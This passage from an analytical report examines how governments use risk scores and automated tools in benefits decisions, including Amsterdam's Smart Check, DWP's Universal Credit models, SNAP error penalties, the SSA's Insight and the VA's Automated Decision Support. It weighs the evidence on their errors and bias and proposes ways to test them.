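Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to an MIT Technology Review story carried by the Pulitzer Center. From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model to screen all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also failed at its main task, as the city ended up with more investigations that were barely more likely than before to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve Smart Check.

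Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low because problem cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. A three-month pilot has few cases in each group, so chance may have played some part. The applicants may also have changed since 2022.

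The data have weaknesses too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. It could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases. Some of its figures for the corrected model also differed from those in its bias report, although the results were in the same direction.

Amsterdam's failure suggests that a careful design process is not evidence that a model works. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city corrected for bias, brought in academics and consultants, chose an explainable model and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. Even a good result on old applications turned out to be weak evidence about new ones. The failure does not show that a fair and useful score is impossible, because it involved one model, trained on labels the city itself considered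 subjective, with a threshold nobody adjusted.

Defenders of risk scores can argue that the pilot worked as intended. Amsterdam had said in advance what the model should achieve, measured its results for each group, and stopped within months. Australia's Human Services department also got alarming results from its Robodebt trial, but launched the scheme anyway. The Amsterdam comparison also revealed that caseworkers were biased against women, a problem that returning to the old process did not fix.

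The city could still have designed the pilot better. Since the model screened every application, the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. If caseworkers had screened a randomly chosen half, the city could have found out whether the model had got worse or the applicants had changed. This design would also have exposed fewer people to an unproven system.

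### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

Since May 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to give risk scores to live requests for advances, early payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Requests with a high score go to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP mixes in a control group of other requests and removes the scores, so caseworkers don't know which requests the model picked. This makes caseworkers less likely to simply defer to the model, and gives DWP the comparison Amsterdam lacked.

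DWP found that the model was about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. A referral typically delayed payment by one day. DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in three years, but cannot say what it cost to develop and run.

The model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud that caseworkers then found in those groups. Of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, DWP could check only age, because too few people had answered its questionnaire about the others. It concluded that the model was still proportionate. It had initially refused to publish its fairness results, saying they could help fraudsters. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee says the case shows why departments need to be open about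 machine learning if they want public trust.

DWP is now testing a model on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, in which agents check whether existing Universal Credit claims are being paid correctly. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. They then have a telephone interview. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was trying out machine learning to choose which claims to review. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab objected that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors, so many people go through an intrusive process for nothing. They also said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. The 2025 audit supports the points about age and nationality, but the assessment it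 described had no usable data on disability.

DWP replied that its staff will always make the decisions, and that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion. Dame Sarah Healey, its most senior official, said DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP also said some of the selection criteria had to stay confidential.

The 21% figure matches DWP's own data. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, including claims where the person had received too little. At the time of the 2025 audit, DWP was choosing claims with simple rules and some random selection, so the figure is better understood as a baseline the new model has to beat than as a measure of its performance.

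The share of DWP's targeted reviews that found an error fell from 32% in 2022–23 to 20% in 2024–25, as the programme grew from about 24,000 reviews a year to more than 900,000. When DWP checked a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, it found errors in 24%, so targeting seemed to do worse than random selection. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are not really comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. It has also claimed that targeting raises the share of reviews that find an error by around 12 percentage points. If that is right, untargeted reviews would find errors worth recording in only about 8 to 12% of claims. DWP already reviews some claims at random, so it could show whether targeting helps by publishing those results next to the targeted ones.

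The reviews probably save more than they cost, despite their low success rate. They cost about £358 million up to March 2025, or roughly £310 each, and DWP puts the savings at £1.17 billion, or about £1,000 each. Much of that figure depends on an estimate of how long overpayments would have continued undetected, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the reviews to lose money. The calculation leaves out the time and worry of the other 79% of claimants reviewed. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. Such interviews can reveal harms that DWP's savings figures omit, although 22 people are too few to show how common those harms are.

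Official answers about these systems need careful reading. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld and how the results varied by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". DWP maintains that claim reviews are not fraud investigations, but an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team. The answer could therefore be true even if a model selects claims for review and so leads indirectly to fraud investigations.

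Few people would object to another of DWP's risk scores, which identifies child maintenance arrangements that may be about to break down so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. This model will sometimes flag the wrong family too, but that family will be offered help it doesn't need rather than asked for bank statements.

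### Food-stamp errors and the rush to buy AI

In the United States, the pressure to adopt new tools comes partly from a federal law. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, helps more than 37 million people buy groceries. The federal government has paid for all the benefits, while the states decide who gets them and how much. Under the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, states that make too many payment errors will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that states will pay 5% of the cost if their error rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. States with error rates below 6% will pay nothing.

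There is a good argument for charging states something, because they have little reason to spend their own money on preventing mistakes when the federal government pays for all of them. The national food stamp error rate rose from 3.2% in 2013 to 10.62% in 2025, the fourth year in a row above 10%, according to Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026). States have responded to the threat of penalties with more training, more quality checks and new technology. Reason wrongly says that more than one dollar in ten went to people who didn't qualify. The rate also includes underpayments and wrong amounts paid to eligible families, and most of the errors are mistakes, not fraud.

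Only nine states had rates under 6% in 2025. At those rates, the other states would owe about $9 billion in total, and several have turned to AI. Michigan, which ran MiDAS, told legislators in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to review more SNAP cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In Florida, legislative leaders added $4 million for an AI contract to the budget on a Sunday, with a final vote due that Friday, according to Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor*. New York City uses AI more modestly, to spot mismatches in the calculations before a staff member processes the case, according to a story on ArcaMax.

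News reports mostly call these tools "AI" without explaining whether they are risk scores, language models or automated arithmetic checks. This matters because an arithmetic check needs much less testing than a model that predicts which applicants are likely to be wrong. Marketplace describes the systems as untested, and advocates told Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that they had seen little evidence of safeguards. In August 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union asked Michigan for evidence that its system works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. It also asked whether the state had obtained the necessary federal approval, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

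The timing of the penalties gives states a reason to rush. For the first bill, a state may use its error rate from either federal fiscal year 2025 or 2026, and the later year ended on 30 September 2026, less than 15 months after the law passed. When the US Department of Agriculture published the 2025 rates in June 2026, states had about three months left to improve. A state that spent a year on a careful pilot would have got the results too late to reduce its first bill.

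The steps in the scale add to the pressure. If a state pays out $1 billion in benefits a year, cutting its error rate from 10.1% to 9.9% reduces its share of that bill from 15% to 10%, which saves $50 million. A $4 million contract is then worth buying if it raises the chance of getting below 10% by more than eight percentage points. For the budget office, even a tool that probably won't work can be a sensible gamble, because if it fails, most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly flags.

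The error rate also leaves out some of the worst mistakes. It covers only the benefits a state pays, so it doesn't count families who are wrongly refused everything. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $200 a month each, and errors add up to $20,000, or 10%. The 100 most complicated households account for half of the errors. If the state drops all 100, it has $10,000 of errors in $180,000 of payments, or 5.6%, and it no longer has to contribute, even though most of those families may have been entitled to something. The federal government tracks wrongful refusals separately, but they don't affect the state's bill. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the penalties, argues in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that a program can be technically accurate and still fail to reach people who need it.

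States could test these tools quickly. Reviewers already take a random sample of SNAP cases each month and work out what each household should have received, in order to calculate the error rate. They also review a sample of refusals. Before a new tool affected any families, a state could run it on last year's samples, compare its flags with the reviewers' findings, and see how it treats complicated applications. If the tool did badly, the state could avoid paying for the contract. A tool that did well could still fail on new applications, as happened in Amsterdam.

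## Social Security disability claims and the case for automation

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) built some tools to move likely approvals up the queue for its disability program, and others to find mistakes in its own decisions. Robodebt, MiDAS and most fraud scores, by contrast, were designed to identify people the government should not have paid. The SSA's tools make a good case for AI in adjudication, partly because the agency introduced them cautiously and partly because its existing process was so slow and inconsistent.

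### How well people decide these claims

A worker qualifies for disability benefits if she cannot do any substantial work because of a medical condition that is expected to last at least a year or to kill her. Officials first check whether she is earning more than a set amount and whether her condition is severe. If it is as serious as one of roughly 200 listed conditions, they approve the claim. Otherwise they decide whether she can still do her old job and, if not, whether she could do any other job that exists in significant numbers. The earnings check is a simple rule, but the decisions about jobs depend on someone's judgement of how long she can stand or concentrate and how much she can lift.

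State officials make the first decision on a disability claim and reconsider it if the claimant asks. Claimants can then have a hearing before an administrative law judge, ask the SSA's Appeals Council to review the result, and go to federal court. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that most people who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year for a result, and that nearly 110,000 died before they got a final decision.

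The result also depends heavily on the judge. In fiscal year 2010, judges approved 67% of claims on average, but individual rates ranged from 8.6% to 99.7%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012). The extremes may exaggerate the problem, because some judges decided very few cases and judges in different regions may see different claimants. *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts*, an analysis of nearly two million claims by the research group TRAC, made the fairer comparison between judges in the same hearing office and still found large gaps that were hard to explain.

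Gaps like these imply a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose one judge would approve 50 of 100 claims and a colleague would approve 80 of the same 100. They would disagree about at least 30 claims. If each claim has one correct answer, one of them is wrong every time they disagree, so together they make at least 30 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 15%. Judges can reasonably differ about a vague standard, so some disagreements may not be mistakes, but the claimant's income still depends on which judge she gets.

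The SSA's own quality review found errors or other inadequacies in 22% of the cases judges decided in 2011, according to a Senate statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Opening Statement at PSI Hearing on Social Security Disability Programs*. The share of claimants who got the wrong result may be lower, since a badly written decision can still be right. The SSA's appeals office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Staff had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave the right answer. This supports the case for software, because a well-timed reminder can help someone who skipped a step by accident.

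### Four tools and the evidence for them

Glaze and colleagues give the fullest account of the SSA's tools, but two of the four authors had a stake in them, which they disclose. Kurt Glaze created the software that checks decisions, and Gerald Ray led much of the work as a senior official in the appeals office.

The agency began by replacing paper files with electronic ones in the 1990s and 2000s. The appeals office then added a questionnaire that led staff through a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Staff had written up each case in their own way, which made the analyses hard to compare. The questionnaire let the office see which hearing offices kept making the same mistake, and it used that information to retrain judges and rewrite unclear policies.

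Each staff member in the appeals office completed 94 cases in fiscal year 2009 and 161 in 2017. It's hard to know how much of the increase came from the software, because managers had also set productivity targets, reorganised the flow of cases and cut training time for new staff from 18 months to five. The figures also don't show whether the decisions got better.

The office trained a fairly simple statistical model on its case-management data to find likely approvals. Staff generally worked on high-scoring cases first. The people deciding the cases did not see the scores, so they could not defer to them. SSA officials said the model was useful but too optimistic. It marked about 10% of cases as likely approvals, but on average only 2.5% to 3% of cases ended in a fully favourable decision. If both figures describe the same pool of cases, at most 30% of the cases the model marked can have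 ended that way.

That would be poor precision for a fraud score, but here a wrong pick meant that one claimant was refused sooner and the people behind her waited a little longer. If all cases take equally long to decide, changing their order does not shorten the average wait. The benefit comes from paying entitled people earlier, but Glaze and colleagues don't report how many days earlier those people were paid.

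A related system, Quick Disability Determinations, picks out claims involving conditions that usually qualify, so that the agency can pay those claims without a costly hearing. Glaze and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it.

The third tool sorted pending appeals into small batches of similar cases, since someone who has just looked up the rules on back injuries can decide the next back injury case faster. The office used this method for only a limited time. It appeared to reduce both processing time and rework, but the case study includes no numbers or comparison group. Weak evidence may have been enough to justify trying the method, which seems unlikely to have done much harm because it changed only the order in which employees handled their cases.

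The most ambitious tool is Insight, which reads the text of a decision and checks it for about 30 types of possible error. For example, if a draft relies on a rule for older workers, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth in the agency's records and warn the writer if the claimant is too young. It uses both hand-written rules and machine learning. It doesn't recommend approving or refusing claims, and staff are trained to treat its warnings as a starting point. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) points out that tools of this kind could let an agency check every decision, whereas its staff would only have time to review a small sample.

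Insight has the best evidence of the four. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the appeals office, where analysts review judges' decisions and recommend what to do with them. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and finished their cases 4.7 days faster. Appeals judges and officers sent back 12.6% of the users' cases because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases.

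The last result is the most persuasive, because somebody other than the analyst judged the work. But analysts chose whether to use Insight, and did so 55% to 60% of the time. More careful analysts may have been more likely to use it, or people may have skipped it on difficult cases. Some of the extra errors recorded could also be false alarms. A second study looked at two types of warning and found that each was right more than 86% of the time, but the other types could be less accurate.

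The evidence from the hearing offices, where judges' staff write the original decisions, is much weaker. The SSA introduced Insight at five sites in September 2017 and extended it to all hearing offices over the following year. It could have compared the early sites with the rest, but it didn't track how many decisions the Appeals Council later sent back, so the auditors couldn't tell whether Insight had improved anything there. In their survey, 16 of 70 users in the hearing offices said it slowed them down and seven said it made them faster. One user explained that most warnings came after the draft was finished, so acting on them meant rewriting it.

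Glaze and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Insight has "proven" that AI and staff together do significantly better than staff alone. That claim is too strong because formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been limited, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the chapter.

Insight also cannot check the hardest part of a decision, because it reads the judge's written decision and basic data about the claimant but does not examine the medical evidence as a judge does. If a judge wrongly believes that a woman can stand for six hours a day and writes a clear, consistent decision on that basis, Insight may not flag the error.

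### What the agency did differently

Insight relied on work the agency had done long before the software was proposed. Old electronic decisions supplied training examples, and the standard template made new ones easy for software to read. The agency's attempt to standardise decisions had also given staff a clearer shared idea of what counted as an error, so they were more likely to agree with Insight's warnings.

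The people who built the tools also knew the work. Glaze was an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science when he pitched Insight in 2015. The appeals office looked for lawyers with backgrounds in fields such as statistics and had them decide cases while developing ideas for tools. A state that buys a finished product to reduce its food-stamp error rate can't easily copy this approach.

Less reassuringly, the appeals office kept quiet about its projects after agency leaders refused early requests for staff, an approach Glaze and colleagues call "stealth innovation". This let it experiment without promising results. Secrecy matters little for a tool that reorders a queue, but would be dangerous for one used to accuse people, because outsiders would learn about its mistakes only from the people it harmed. Glaze and colleagues reasonably suggest that riskier pilots should get more review.

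### Wrong approvals and wrong accusations

A wrong approval would cost roughly $59,000 over three years, based on the main disability insurance benefit's average of about $1,634 a month in 2026. But taxpayers share that cost, and the agency can stop the payments after one of its periodic medical reviews. The cost of a wrong accusation falls on one person, who may have no savings, and penalties like Michigan's can make the bill several times larger than the benefits in dispute.

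A claimant whom Quick Disability Determinations overlooks goes through the ordinary process, so she waits longer but can still be approved. The list of severe conditions works the same way. The Social Security Administration calls it a "screen in" step because officials never refuse a claim merely for failing to match the list.

Even so, fast approval needs a high threshold. Suppose a wrong approval costs the public $59,000, and making an entitled person wait in the ordinary queue causes $6,000 of harm through debt and hardship. For a claim with probability *p* of being valid, the expected cost of fast approval is (1 − *p*) × $59,000, and the expected cost of the queue is *p* × $6,000. Fast approval is better only if *p* is above about 91%. The agency can be this strict because people will still look at every claim below the threshold.

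Wrong approvals are harder to notice than wrong denials because claimants rarely appeal an approval. In fiscal years 2014 and 2015, the SSA checked only 1.6% of judges' approvals before paying them. An agency that automates approvals should therefore check a random sample of them, or it may mistake a lack of complaints for accuracy.

The hearing offices first required writers to use Insight only for fully favourable decisions, with plans to extend the requirement to refusals. During that time, approving a claim required an extra check that refusing one did not. This could have discouraged some approvals, though nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

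### Comparing AI with real officials

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that agencies should ask whether a tool does better than their actual staff at a specific task, rather than compare it with the patient official who reads the whole file, as critics of automation often do. People get tired, favour evidence that confirms their first impression, and have racial and gender biases. The paper cites research suggesting that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. That figure is a projection, and predicting crime is a different task from deciding whether someone can work. Differences in how disability judges decide claims are better evidence for the paper's argument.

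Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that agencies handling huge numbers of cases have struggled with accuracy even though they give people court-like hearings. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that nearly half of food-stamp denials in 2023 were improper or made without adequate notice. An automated tool could make many mistakes and still improve on this record.

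Agencies should compare software with the people who now decide claims, but they have to measure how well both perform. A poor human record leaves room for improvement but doesn't show that a particular program will do better. Ho and colleagues say agencies need clear benchmarks to tell whether people or software are more likely to wrongly deprive someone of benefits. Measuring consistency isn't enough, because a program that refused every claim would be consistent but would wrongly refuse everyone who was eligible.

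Inconsistent decisions also make poor training data, as old investigations do for fraud scores, because when two judges disagree, the data don't show which was right. Glaze and colleagues warn that this may limit the accuracy of a model trained on them. They recommend using software to improve human decisions first, and training a system to decide claims only once the records are good enough.

Another objection is that a national program repeats an error everywhere, while a judge who misreads a rule gets it wrong only in his own caseload, typically 500 to 700 cases a year. Coglianese and Lai reply that one program is easier to correct than a large number of people. That is true once somebody has found the error, but disagreement between judges often reveals errors, and if every office makes the same mistake, their results will agree.

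Using the same software for decisions and appeals can weaken the appeals. The SSA uses Insight both when staff draft a decision and when analysts review it on appeal. If the program misses a type of error at the first stage, it will probably miss it at the second, so the claimant depends on the analyst to notice it without the software's help.

A claimant may also find an automated decision harder to challenge. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes people with disabilities going to court over state benefit tools that were extremely difficult to understand and often cut or denied their support. Its evidence on how often this happened comes from people directly involved, so it doesn't establish an error rate. A claimant can at least point to a finding in a judge's decision and say why it is wrong, although judges can give poor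 reasons too, as the 22% figure suggests. Claimants can still do this when Insight is used, and it may even help them because it prompts the judge's staff to fix gaps in the reasoning.

Claimants need a fuller explanation when they are refused benefits than when they are approved. El Cronista reports that in October 2026 the SSA began sending some people who won their hearings a shorter notice, with a more detailed worksheet available on request. Few of them will want to contest the decision. If the agency shortened its refusals in the same way, claimants would have less information to use in an appeal.

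### Whether the gradual approach has lasted

The SSA's newer tools mostly resemble the old ones. One, called IMAGEN, searches medical records for passages relevant to a claim. The federal Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes plans to improve it and to flag problems in the reasons staff give for decisions. The fund expects this to save thousands of hours a year. Senators Wyden and Crapo have asked the agency how it judges whether IMAGEN and Insight are succeeding, and when it would stop using them.

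In August 2026 the Social Security Administration expanded a system for exchanging electronic health records. An official said it delivers complete records "within seconds or minutes" (Robles, 2026, *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*). This is another low-risk use, as long as staff remember that a complete download can still lack records from a doctor who isn't on the network. On its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the agency now calls AI "super intelligence" and says it has used the technology for more than 20 years.

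The Social Security Administration cut more than 7,100 jobs, over 13% of its workforce, and closed six of its ten regional offices, according to RecentlyHeard's *Social Security Unraveling*, an article by three professors of social work. It also put more AI on its public phone lines. The professors interviewed 52 advocates who help people claim benefits, and concluded that getting disability benefits had become harder. Advocates see the cases that go wrong, so their accounts can't show how typical these problems are.

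Ho and colleagues criticise this combination of layoffs and hasty automation across the government. They blame the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, for presenting a false choice between a failing bureaucracy and untested technology. There is no public evidence that the SSA has handed disability decisions to AI. But its earlier success relied on having staff to spare. The appeals office put about 6% of its staff on long-range analysis, and experienced lawyers labelled the training data. Insight's warnings also help only if somebody has time to look into them.

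The agency's results since the cuts are mixed. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell from 1.26 million in June 2024 to about 831,000 in February 2026, according to Financial Express' *How will Social Security’s new disability benefit review changes affect millions?*. International Business Times UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* reports that the number then rose to 911,000 by 30 September. First decisions took 185 days on average, 24 days less than a year earlier, but over the same year the number of people waiting for a hearing grew from about 281,000 to 358,000.

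These figures can't show whether AI helped. The hearing backlog could grow because faster first decisions send refused claimants to hearings sooner, or because rushed officials are refusing more valid claims. The agency could distinguish between these explanations by publishing how often judges overturn recent refusals compared with earlier years. But in June 2025 it removed phone waits and disability processing times from its website. Its dashboard later showed processing times again. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) found that callers wait longer than the agency's publicised phone figure indicates.

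## Machine-made case summaries for veterans' claims and asylum decisions

The SSA's Insight software checks draft decisions. An official sees a case summary earlier, often before forming a view of the claim, so the summary can change her decision without recommending one. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has software that summarises medical evidence for disability claims, and the UK Home Office has a language model that summarises asylum interviews. Both departments stress that a person makes the decision, but that is less reassuring if the person has mostly seen what the software picked out.

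### How a summary steers a decision

Suppose an asylum seeker named Dawit says early in his interview that police in Ethiopia arrested him in 2013. A hundred questions later, he explains that he meant 2013 in the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven to eight years behind the Gregorian calendar, so the arrest was in early 2021. A letter from a human rights group also gives the year as 2021. If a summary includes his first answer and the date in the letter but not his explanation, he will appear to be lying.

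An official who reads the whole transcript will find the explanation. But she may read it quickly because she thinks she already knows what it contains, and nothing in the summary prompts her to look for a missing fact. Page references would help her check the summary's statements, but not find a fact it leaves out. Three barristers who examined the Home Office's tools had this in mind when they wrote that the tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate important facts", according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

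Software can also affect which evidence exists. If it marks a file as complete, officials might never order the medical examination that would have supported the claim. An official who reads every page would still not know what the examination would have found.

Summaries can also help. Tired officials overlook facts in long files, and a good summary might include some of them. A fair test would have experts list the important facts in a set of files, then count how many of those facts officials find with a summary and without one. Neither department seems to have published such a test.

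### A veteran's claim in Automated Decision Support

Veterans can get monthly payments for injuries and illnesses connected to their military service. A VA employee called a rater decides whether the condition stems from service and how severe it is. The VA also has a legal "duty to assist" veterans in obtaining the evidence they need. The programme paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and relatives in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress by the GAO's chief scientist (Thomas, 2026).

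The VA introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support in December 2021. The Beam, an investigative newsroom at Arizona State University, describes how it works in a story KSL carried in November 2026. When a veteran files a claim for a condition the tool covers, it collects the veteran's medical records from the VA and from military service, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It then checks whether the claim has enough evidence for a rater to decide it. If not, it orders a medical examination. Otherwise the claim goes to a rater, who uses the summary as a reference.

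A keyword search for "asthma" would miss a service record that mentions wheezing and an inhaler but never uses the word. It would also match a record that says "no history of asthma", which counts against the claim. A careful rater could correct either mistake by reading the records. If the tool wrongly marks an examination as unnecessary, the mistake is harder to correct, because the rater has to notice that the examination report is missing and send the claim back for one.

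Failing to provide a necessary examination is a duty-to-assist error that can be costly for the veteran. Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine with joint and back pain, applied for compensation in November 2024, and the VA refused it for most of his conditions. His attorney asked for a higher-level review, in which another official re-examines the decision. The VA then admitted errors in collecting his medical evidence, and he eventually received payments for some of the conditions. The Beam doesn't establish that Automated Decision Support handled his claim, and a human employee could have made the same errors.

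The tool's use has grown quickly. VA budget documents credit it with nearly 300,000 claim decisions in 2023, or about 25,000 a month, although raters made the final judgements. By April 2026 it was handling up to 50,000 a month. The VA plans to use it on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

The department has good reasons to want faster evidence-gathering, since about 80% of its 600,000 pending claims were at that stage in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. MeriTalk reports that in February the backlog fell below 100,000 claims for the first time since May 2020 (the backlog includes only claims that have waited a long time). Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that automation had played a central role in speeding up claims by taking over routine tasks.

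### Whether the tool caused more errors

The Beam found that errors in gathering evidence rose sharply as the VA expanded the tool.

| | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in gathering evidence | about 66,000 | over 329,000 |
| Share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back | 23% | 35% |

The VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the rise to more appeals, because the number of denials sent to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. The VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so more appeals will reveal more errors even if its work is no worse.

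The growth in appeals could explain most of the increase in the error count. If appeals had quadrupled since 2021 and the number of errors found per appeal had stayed the same, the VA would have counted about 264,000 errors in 2026. That would account for three quarters of the increase from 66,000 to 329,000. Appeals explain less of the increase if some of their growth came between 2020 and 2021, before the error figures begin.

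The number of appeals can't by itself explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of them. If anything, the share might fall as appeals become more common, because more people with weaker cases appeal. When The Beam asked Slaven about the rising share, he did not address it.

A change in who appeals could still explain the rise in the share of appeals sent back. Suppose reviewers send back 60% of strong appeals and 14% of weak ones. If strong appeals grow from 20% to 46% of the total, the overall share sent back rises from 23% to 35%, even if the quality of the VA's original decisions stays the same. This might happen if lawyers learned that a missing examination is easy to prove and took on more of those cases. No public evidence shows that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

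Other things could have led to more errors in the same years. The PACT Act of 2022 extended benefits to more veterans who had been exposed to toxic substances, which brought in more claims and made some of them harder to decide. Thomas also describes weak oversight of the contractors who carry out medical examinations and gaps in the training of claims staff. Since January 2025 the VA has lost 2,700 claims examiners, according to Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees its technology. The VA's statistics do not separate human errors from software errors.

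The VA's main evidence of quality is that it decides about 94% of issues correctly, its best 12-month result in two years but still below its target of 96%. The sample includes approvals as well as denials, so the result isn't skewed by which veterans choose to appeal. But the measure scores each medical condition separately. If a veteran claims for five conditions and the VA has an independent 94% chance of getting each one right, it gets all five right only 73% of the time. The 94% also combines claims that went through the tool with claims that did not, and the two-year comparison does not cover the period before the tool existed.

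More direct evidence comes from people who work with the tool. When the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, visited VA offices in Chicago, Louisville and Puerto Rico in 2025, employees said the tool often missed details and failed to extract critical evidence. AFGE, a union that represents 320,000 VA employees, including frontline benefits staff, makes similar complaints about the software that screens private medical records. Its *Statement for the Record* (2026) says the software misreads which conditions veterans are claiming and marks some claims as ready for a decision when they are not. It also says many private records spend 15 to 30 days in automated review before staff can see them, so the software may be slowing some claims down. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its members are the people most likely to notice these mistakes.

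The Beam found two Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions that show such errors can affect outcomes, though two cases can't show how common the errors are. In a 2024 case, the VA had proposed to cut a veteran's compensation for hearing loss. A review found that an automated system had missed relevant evidence in his records. After he submitted more records, the VA raised his disability rating instead. In a 2025 case, the VA had refused a claim for asthma without giving the veteran an asthma examination. The judge found "significant discrepancies" between the automated summary and the veteran's treatment records, and sent the claim back.

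In an older audit, the VA's inspector general reviewed 60 high blood pressure claims that had gone through an automated system introduced in December 2021. This seems to be the same programme under an earlier name. Fox News reports that 16 of the claims (27%) ended in a wrong decision. Even if the 60 claims were a random sample, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 39%. The VA has had years to improve the system since then.

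The tool probably causes some errors, but nobody has shown that it causes more than staff would make without it. John Niles, a lawyer for veterans, overstated the case when he told The Beam there "can be no doubt" that the tool contributes to the rise. Slaven's statement that there is no evidence is also weak, because only the VA could easily collect it, and the VA has not published any.

The VA could settle the question with an experiment. For a condition the tool already covers, staff would gather the evidence by hand for a random half of the claims. Reviewers who did not know which claims had gone through the tool would then check a random sample from each half, including claims that nobody had appealed. A sample of about 4,000 claims from each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, and the tool handles that many claims in under three days. For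 each error, the reviewers should also record whether the tool missed evidence in the file, the rater overlooked something in the summary, or nobody obtained the evidence.

A cheaper method would use the tool's gradual expansion. The VA could compare error rates for a condition before and after it began using the tool, and check them against error rates for conditions it was still handling manually in the same months. This will become harder if the tool reaches 90% of claims, because few manual cases will be left for comparison.

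The comparison might favour the tool, since staff also make many mistakes. The inspector general estimated that claims processors mishandled about 34% of cases (9,300 of 27,100) in which the VA proposed or made a cut to disability pay, according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*. The original report, VA OIG (2026), found that claims were still being closed prematurely in the first nine months of 2025. Cutting a benefit involves different steps from deciding a new claim, so the 34% isn't a proper baseline, but it shows that manual work can be unreliable.

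### Survivors' benefits granted without an official

A different VA system decides some claims with no person involved. The claims are for monthly payments to the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. News reports sometimes describe these as pension decisions because the Pension and Fiduciary Service runs the system.

The rule-based system extracts data from scanned documents, such as death certificates and application forms. If a claim meets all the conditions, the system grants the benefit, authorises the payment and produces the letter. It never refuses anyone, because any claim it cannot grant goes to a member of staff. This resembles the SSA's "screen in" approach, except that nobody has to review the approvals.

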